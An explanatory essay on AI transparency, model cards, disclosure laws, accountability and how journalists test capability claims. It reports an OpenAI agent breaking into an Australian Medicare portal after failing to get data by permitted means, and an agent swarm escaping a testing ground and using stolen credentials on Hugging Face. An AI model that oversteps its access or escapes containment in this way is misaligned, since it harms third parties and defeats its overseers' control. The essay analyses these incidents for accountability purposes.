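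The 2025 scores fit this explanation. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. IBM advertises its models by pointing to rivals' biased outputs and use of pirated data. The groups are small, though, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling its models to businesses.

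Five of the biggest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues think that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking can push the lowest-scoring companies towards the middle without giving those already there much reason to improve.

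IBM's score shows that a company can publish almost everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the leading developers could do the same with little commercial harm. IBM estimated that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million in total, so a competitor would gain much less from learning how to copy it than from learning how to copy a leading model.

### The developers' reasons

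Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary and that the company withheld it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

Google gave the most specific explanations for withholding information. It said that if people knew where its training data came from, they could plant harmful material there for the next model to learn. It also said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with details of the model's design, and could help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Google added that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects and that the cost of developing a model is confidential.

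Some of this is convincing. Someone who knew the main sources of a company's data could try to poison them, and a rival could learn something from the exact amount of computing used. But companies can sometimes disclose security practices without weakening them. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, in enough detail to earn the point.

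These reasons also mostly concern how companies build their models. They don't explain why a company would withhold how often a finished model invents facts or fails in a particular language. A competitor could learn little from that about how to build a better model.

Security is a better reason for withholding the details of some risk tests. If a developer published every prompt that got its model to explain how to make a weapon, people could use the prompts, and future models could learn the test. The developer could still publish how often the model failed and let a trusted outsider see the prompts. Only IBM released enough for anyone to repeat its risk tests, though the other developers may have been right to withhold the details of tests like these.

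Developers can let people download their models and still disclose little about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their main models for download and averaged only about 30 on the index. Developers that offer downloads sometimes argue that this is transparency enough, and outsiders can test these models without asking permission. But a small clinic that downloads one still has to find its weaknesses by itself, even if the developer already knows them.

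### Who reads the documents

Published limitations can help only if someone reads them and acts differently. After Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, Stanford HAI reported. This shows that the lawmakers cared whether a company publishes a card, but not necessarily what the card contains.

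Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with test results, including government evaluators, company engineers and an assistant to an EU politician. Technical staff wanted the exact settings so they could repeat tests. Policy staff had little time and wanted a plain account of what a result meant, who had reported it and what was wrong with it. One 200-page document can hardly suit both groups, so the Evaluation Cards website has a summary view and a research view. The interviewees generally liked the site. But the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and asked for their opinions without measuring whether the site improved their decisions.

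In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they worked with either ordinary model cards or interactive ones, which let readers explore the model's behaviour. Interactivity helped analysts without special training find their way around and question the model. The study did not test whether they would reject an unsuitable model.

For Liang's study of 32,111 model cards, the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads then rose moderately. Better documentation doesn't seem to put people off, which should reassure developers. But a detailed card also explains what a model is for and how to run it, so the result doesn't show how readers responded to the stated limitations.

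Randomised experiments with chatbots have measured how people respond to warnings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people either logic questions from a law school entrance test or pictures from which to estimate numbers. Participants answered each question alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw reasoning that did not state the answer outright.

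These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who becomes suspicious of all advice will also reject some that is correct.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began some answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

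Both experiments tested messages that appeared beside an answer while someone was deciding whether to trust it. A model card reaches readers much earlier, if at all, and often reaches a different person. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that the card for one version of Whisper, the transcription model that fabricated a mention of a man with a knife, listed autonomous decision-making as an inappropriate use. Doctors still use Whisper for notes on patients. This doesn't quite go against the card, because a doctor who reads a transcript and then chooses a treatment is still making the decision. The engineer who installed the program may have read the warning, but the doctor needs a note beside the drug name saying to check it against the recording.

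## When disclosure makes a developer answerable

A warning the doctor never sees may still help a court, a regulator or a hospital's lawyers. Gebru and Mitchell's argument depends on this, because they expect outsiders to hold a company responsible once it publishes its results and limitations. But publishing a failure rate doesn't by itself give anyone power over the company.

### From publication to accountability

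In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor that has to explain its conduct and a forum, such as a journalist, a court or a parliament, that can question and judge the actor. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits a company just as well.

By this definition, a company that voluntarily publishes a model card for nobody in particular is transparent but not accountable. For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum doesn't always impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

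For an AI developer, this amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. The developer states something specific enough to be wrong.
2. Someone who can question the developer reads it.
3. That person can check it, or can get somebody else to.
4. The developer faces consequences if the statement is false or missing.

The transcription developer reports invented sentences in 12 of every 1,000 transcripts. If a hospital read that figure, found them in 50 of its own first 1,000 transcripts and cancelled the contract, the case would complete all four steps. A warning that transcripts "may contain errors" would fail at the first step.

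The chain can break after the first step even when the statement is good. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten reasons why seeing a system is not the same as controlling it. Some are about readers, because transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. An organisation can also hide what matters among what doesn't, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

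Published code and data may also be of little use for checking a system. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", engineers with full access to the system could not say exactly where the problem arose, so publishing the code would hardly have helped anyone else. A system that keeps changing may also stop matching its published description. These are good reasons not to rely on published code or data, but they apply less to published results, because a hospital can count a model's invented sentences without knowing what causes them.

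Ananny and Crawford also point out that publicity changes the behavior only of those it can hurt. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far been powerful enough to resist calls for openness. When people see wrongdoing exposed and nothing happens, they may just become more cynical. Better task results cannot solve this problem, so some of the consequences have to come from the law, which can punish companies for false statements or require accurate disclosures.

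### Punishing false claims

In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an advertisement is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It contains a statement, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

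The FTC doesn't need to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Under a related policy, advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises an error rate it never measured breaks this rule even if its guess turns out to be right. The rule therefore comes close to making capability hype an offence, since compliance depends on the evidence the company had when it made the claim.

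Workado, a small American company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the model behind it could classify only academic writing effectively. Workado settled without paying a fine. It had to email its customers about the settlement and may not make such claims again without reliable evidence.

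DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Under a settlement finalized in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with false statements to investors. Presto Automation, then a listed company, sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and said the software eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

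These cases succeeded because each company had made a claim about a particular job. Workado named an accuracy rate, so a tester could show that it was wrong. DoNotPay's slogan was vaguer, but people know what lawyers do, so it could still be checked. The FTC does not usually pursue boasts that reasonable people would not take literally. If Workado had called its detector "uncannily perceptive", the FTC would have had nothing to test. A tweet that models may be "slightly conscious" is safe from the FTC for much the same reason, since scientists cannot check it either. The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer untestable claims, the kind that Gebru and Mitchell most disliked.

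None of the three was a leading AI developer, and the sums were small. A settlement can deter further violations, because a company that breaks an FTC order can face much larger penalties. But a company deciding whether to exaggerate for the first time may be willing to risk a refund and an embarrassing email to customers.

### Laws that require disclosure

A rule against false statements does little about a company that stays silent. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, require developers to disclose some information, although much of it never reaches the public.

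| Law | What the developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | The public |
| EU AI Act | Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build products on the model |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Reports of serious incidents | Regulators |
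| SB 53 | Intended uses, restrictions on use and supported languages | The public |
| SB 53, for the largest developers | A safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public |
| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts heavier duties on those with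 annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The EU law is stronger on limitations, but the disclosure it requires is less public. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. A company that puts a model into a transcription product should therefore receive a description of the model's weaknesses, but a hospital that buys the product has no right to see that description under this rule. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is among the most powerful.

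Another part of the EU law comes closer to what Gebru and Mitchell wanted. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, it requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A buyer's supplier may therefore not yet be bound by it.

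California's SB 53 requires developers to publish intended uses, but its rules on risk mostly cover catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that invents a knife attack in a medical note would not meet that definition. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that published a false error rate for transcription would instead risk action by the FTC.

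Disclosure requirements may also achieve less than their supporters expect. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws on training data, including a separate California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their datasets. The paper describes three gaps: what a law requires may not serve its purpose, compliance may go unchecked, and the information may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

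AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its data include personal information. People cannot learn from the answer whether their own medical records are among the data. An outsider also cannot reliably check the answer by questioning the model, since a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. Questioning the model cannot reveal at all whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay that the company reported. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from the workers, suppliers or consumers who know the truth.

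Limitation statements are easier to check, at least when they include a failure rate for a task. A regulator can buy the product and test it, as the FTC's case against Workado shows. The EU and California could take advantage of this by requiring developers to publish failure rates for the uses they advertise, but their laws don't require this of developers of general models.

### Limitation statements in court

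A company that admits a fault gives evidence to anyone it later harms. If a patient receives the wrong drug because the model invented a sentence, the developer's own figure of 12 in 1,000 proves that it knew this happened. The developer can also cite the figure in its defense, replying that it warned the hospital and told staff to check every drug name.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case in Georgia, shows how a general warning can help protect a company from liability. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen ChatGPT's warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist checked the answer, soon found that it was false and never published it.

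Walters also argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes, but the judge held that knowing mistakes were possible was not enough to show that OpenAI knew this statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The general warning therefore helped OpenAI as a disclaimer without counting against it as an admission. A precise failure rate for accusations against real people would have been far more useful to the journalist than the general warning, but it might also have been more damaging to OpenAI.

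A company can't always avoid responsibility for misleading a customer by pointing to correct information elsewhere. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that people could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the airline's website correctly said that they could not. Air Canada refused the refund and, as a Canadian tribunal understood its argument, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this remarkable and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Gebru and Mitchell had feared that people would blame a product's supposed mind for its company's decisions, but the tribunal rejected that argument in this case.

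Under the FTC's advertising policy, accurate details further down may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. A developer that advertises an AI doctor on a billboard therefore cannot count on a disclaimer under the chat window to correct the impression the billboard gives.

A warning risks leaving users to catch a model's errors themselves. According to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), companies can misuse transparency to shift accountability onto users, and people without technical training bear more of the burden. A patient told to "check important information" has to find errors that the developer could not prevent. Courts could discourage such notices by asking whether a warning was specific enough to act on, as American courts already do with warnings on drugs and machinery. A warning to "check every drug name" would then protect a developer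 more than a notice that its model "can make mistakes".

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

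Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September.

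OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials.

The failure to report the breach promptly was mostly OpenAI's. The prime minister's office heard of the breach after 92 days, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done for up to 54 of those 83 days, which is a failure of monitoring, but for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the agency. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, which looks slow for a break-in to a public health system but was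 only a tenth of the delay.

Checking worked fairly well once it began. The email explained that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page without a password, so the agency's specialists knew what to look for. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency could not verify this just by confirming the weakness. It would need its own records of what the agent did on the server, or access to OpenAI's.

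The consequences came from politicians. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) also reports the complaint. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. These count as consequences on Bovens's definition, but they depended on the victim being a government, since a small clinic whose server an agent had entered could not have complained at the United Nations.

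Existing disclosure laws would probably have made little difference. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents, a category centred on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and a break-in to a statistics portal seems to fall outside it. Even if the deadline had applied, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the agency, but the report would have gone to California rather than to the agency.

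A better model card would not have warned Services Australia either, because model cards and system cards are for people who choose to use a product, and the agency had not chosen to use this agent. When something goes wrong, developers should be required to quickly tell the people whom an agent might affect without their knowledge, by writing to an address that someone checks.

### Trade secrets and accredited outsiders

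Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Mitchell answered in the testimony to the senators that transparency can mean publishing all the training data, but it can also mean showing details to a few trusted people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Regulators should not let companies draw them into arguing about the problems of full publication when limited disclosure would do. Mitchell suggested disclosure to accredited parties and compared it to financial auditing, in which outsiders examine private accounts in confidence.

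Ananny and Crawford likewise reject the choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) identifies two intermediate kinds of disclosure in the EU's AI Act, to governments and to companies further down the supply chain. The index counts only what developers publish, because everyone can use that information and the researchers can verify it.

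A transcription developer could disclose different information to different groups. Anyone could read the failure rate and the advice to check drug names. Hospitals considering the product could see results for different accents and microphones. An accredited auditor could listen to the test recordings, which nobody should publish because they contain patients' private conversations. This arrangement would protect patients' privacy and let the developer keep its training methods secret from competitors.

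Shen and colleagues describe an even narrower form of access to training data, in which someone submits a document and learns only whether it is in the data. An author could use this to check for a copied novel. But the same passage may appear in several sources, and it may be unclear whether a partial match counts. It is also much easier to test whether a developer used the data it listed than to find out whether it left something off the list.

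Mitchell's answer deals well with the objection about secrets, but the public then has to trust the auditor. A financial auditor publishes an opinion on a listed company's accounts even though the evidence stays private. AI auditors would need a similar right to publish their conclusions, including unwelcome ones. They would also depend on the company's employees to show them where to look.

### The OpenAI dismissals

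Some of these difficulties appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety became public. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

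OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

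The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said he was told verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed a request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site and any wrongdoing in their contact with METR.

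The published evidence is not enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not describing employees' misconduct in public, but without those details outsiders have nothing to check. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but they come from people defending their own reputations, and Wang's has nothing to do with METR. Even if a company has a sound case against an employee, the way it handles the dismissal could harm an outside investigation if other staff conclude that it is dangerous to speak frankly with the investigators.

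The main practical concern in the letter was that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access. This risk exists whatever the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI chose METR as an auditor, controlled what METR could see and employed METR's technical contact. METR could correct OpenAI's account only with OpenAI's cooperation. An accredited auditor with a legal right to documents and interviews would be in a stronger position.

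Employees who speak to outsiders also need protection. Mitchell had told the senators that a company can easily retaliate against a whistleblower and claim another reason, especially where it can dismiss staff without giving one. As far as Mitchell could tell, this made the existing protections "virtually meaningless". SB 53 has since added protections for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. That list does not include evaluators hired by the company, so SB 53 may not protect an employee who the company thinks has told an evaluator too much.

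## How journalists test or repeat capability claims

Journalists can question a company without needing a legal right of access, and a critical article is one of the informal consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability. Gebru and Mitchell wanted reporters to use this power instead of "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems", and other critics soon gave examples of bad coverage. Studies of larger samples suggest that these examples were not typical of the best newspapers, at least before ChatGPT.

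### Eighteen mistakes in AI reporting

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts common mistakes into four groups: misleading comparisons between software and people, exaggerated or false claims, reliance on sources with a vested interest, and neglect of limitations. The two Princeton computer scientists introduced the list in a post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, where they report reviewing more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

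They found 19 problems in a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork. The Times wrote that its auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", when it only compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The feature also cited a study as evidence that machine learning can teach better than human tutors, but the study never mentions machine learning. Nearly all the sources worked for the company.

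CNN reported the same year that AI might be as good as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The research behind the story found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN quoted an expert who said the real story was the shoddy standard of testing, but put the quotation near the end.

These are bad mistakes, but the checklist doesn't show how common they were. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how many articles contained each one, and seven of their 18 examples come from the Bakpax feature.

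In a reply to a New York Times Magazine article about language models, Bender advised readers to "resist the urge to be impressed." Hiltzik repeated her advice in the Los Angeles Times, in *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*. Gebru complained to The Markup that the magazine article's writer, Steven Johnson, had interviewed start-up executives and presented the models as magic. Johnson answered that taking language models seriously was not just hype.

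Bender's advice makes sense as a warning to check before reacting, because fluent text impresses people before anyone has tested what the model can do. But a reporter who refuses to be impressed still has to test the claim.

### What studies of the coverage found

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed the research for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, and concluded that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in their country's established media, and a review of 30 studies found that most of them described largely positive coverage.

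Most of these studies predate the boom in generative AI. Counts of the people reporters quoted also don't show whether the reporters checked what they were told.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found more caution in three leading American newspapers. They examined 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 in the Wall Street Journal, 60 in the New York Times and 48 in the Washington Post. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Most articles used neither grandiose language nor the language of disappointment, though the latter was more common. The term "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used it tended to criticise it.

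Vicsek and colleagues quote Gebru and Mitchell's article as an example of disappointment. Some of the caution they measured in the newspapers therefore came from people complaining that the newspapers weren't cautious enough.

Their results fit Nielsen's review better than they first seem to, because coverage can be mildly positive and full of company sources without promising a revolution. Vicsek and colleagues also coded articles for language, not accuracy. The sentence about a grader that "teaches itself how to score" contains no superlatives, so it probably wouldn't have counted as hype, even though it was false. The study period ended five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't cover how the same papers handled the boom that followed.

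The clearest differences depended on whom the reporters had quoted:

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% |

People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems as well as company staff. Calling an outsider may make an article more critical, but the subject could explain much of the pattern, because a reporter writing up a product launch will tend to call the company and one investigating a biased algorithm will tend to call its critics. Reporters who quoted only people with a stake didn't always agree with them. About a fifth of those 52 articles were mainly negative because the journalists criticised the product themselves, which happened much more often at the New York Times than at the Wall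 Street Journal.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines the AI boom through the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI had invited users to "Ask me anything", although the early ChatGPT could not look anything up and often got facts wrong. The Times then added drama by publishing a long exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and by describing an "arms race" between technology companies. According to Bareis, the newspaper used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the Times he was concerned when people talked about a "race".

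Bareis chose the articles by hand and interpreted them without counting how many used each theme, so the study is better evidence of how a newspaper can add to hype than of how often this one did. Talk of a race was also partly accurate, since Microsoft and Google were rushing to release rival products.

### Six questions for a capability claim

In a 2023 guide for reporters, Kapoor and two journalists, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, advised them to question a company's data and look into its labour practices. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane told them that reporters who just repeat what a model's producer has said "end up becoming a PR machine themselves", as quoted in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*. To avoid this, a reporter can turn the parts of a task evaluation into six questions:

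1. What task did the system do?
2. How many times did it try, and how often did it succeed?
3. What is the comparison: a person, an older model or earlier work?
4. Who chose the test, ran it and marked it?
5. What was the setup, including tools, human help and missing safeguards?
6. What failed?

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is a 2022 Bloomberg story about an algorithm that forecast crime with "90% accuracy". To test that claim, a reporter would need to ask what counted as a correct forecast and whether a program that made the same forecast every day could have done nearly as well.

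In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions people had already published. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different task from solving open problems. A reporter who called Bloom would have been able to correct the story before publication. The following May, Bloom put his name to a paper verifying that an unreleased OpenAI model had answered a question Erdős asked in 1946. A reporter who had stopped listening to the company after the October claim would have missed that result.

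For a challenge called First Proof, eleven mathematicians wrote ten research problems that had never appeared online and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) confirms that the company tried all ten. OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one and said it had probably solved at least five. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, gave both the number solved and the number attempted, which is rare. But the problems weren't impossible, since the mathematicians had already solved them.

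### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, so 372 is a better measure of what the model had done than 722. Reporters also needed to know how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the number at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

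That rate would be low for an exam but is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open, especially since, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the model mostly received one prompt for each. However, "solutions or progress" covers very different achievements, so a careful story would have said how many of the 372 problems the model solved completely.

OpenAI ran the model itself, but outsiders could check the results. About 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A program called Lean checks every logical step in the code, so a specialist only has to confirm that the code states the right problem. Human readers have to check the other 400 or so manuscripts line by line.

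Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's headline, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), gave both numbers, so readers could see that about 0.4% had been withdrawn. That percentage was not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day. Reporters could learn more about the model's weaknesses from the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no progress, and they could ask the company for a list.

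Some researchers objected that the model was closed. This matters more for the success rate than for the proofs, which are right or wrong regardless of who wrote them. Without access to the model, outsiders cannot test it on another 4,000 problems to see whether it makes progress on 9% again. They also cannot tell how OpenAI chose the original problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

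The release confirmed that the model could do original mathematics on a large scale, but didn't show what this would do for anyone else. Coverage sometimes conflated the two. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) used the words "OpenAI says" when reporting that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had produced results on long-standing open problems. It then stated without attribution that such abilities could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering.

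Axios could have stated as fact that an internal version of Astra had proved new theorems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, had already presented the model's results in many of the same fields, with a Lean certificate for each argument. The reporter could have kept "OpenAI says" for the cost of finding the solutions, which the company put at roughly $2,000 and outsiders could not check. The prediction about medicine needed different evidence.

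### The Mythos claims

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were harder to test than a published mathematical proof, because publishing unfixed security flaws helps criminals. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own systems, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

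The claim covers two tasks, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw, for example to take over a computer. A reporter who wrote only about "hacking" would have missed the difference between the two.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests in unusual detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code in an environment sealed off from the internet, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found one that people had missed for 27 years. The successful run cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this headline-friendly figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and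 cost almost $20,000, though it turned up several dozen other findings.

They also measured how well the model could exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, a success rate of 72.4% over 250 trials according to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the system card's chapter on hacking. But almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, the model gained full control in 4.4% of trials, although it made at least partial progress in 85.2%.

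It would therefore be wrong to report that Mythos Preview could take control through 72% of Firefox's flaws. But the two bugs are not a reason to dismiss the result, because an attacker needs only one that works, and the earlier model was tested on the same bugs and almost never exploited them.

Anthropic couldn't describe over 99% of the flaws it had found because they were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes, short codes computed from documents they were holding back. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws it had reported by the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August at the latest, so reporters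 could have scheduled a check for that date.

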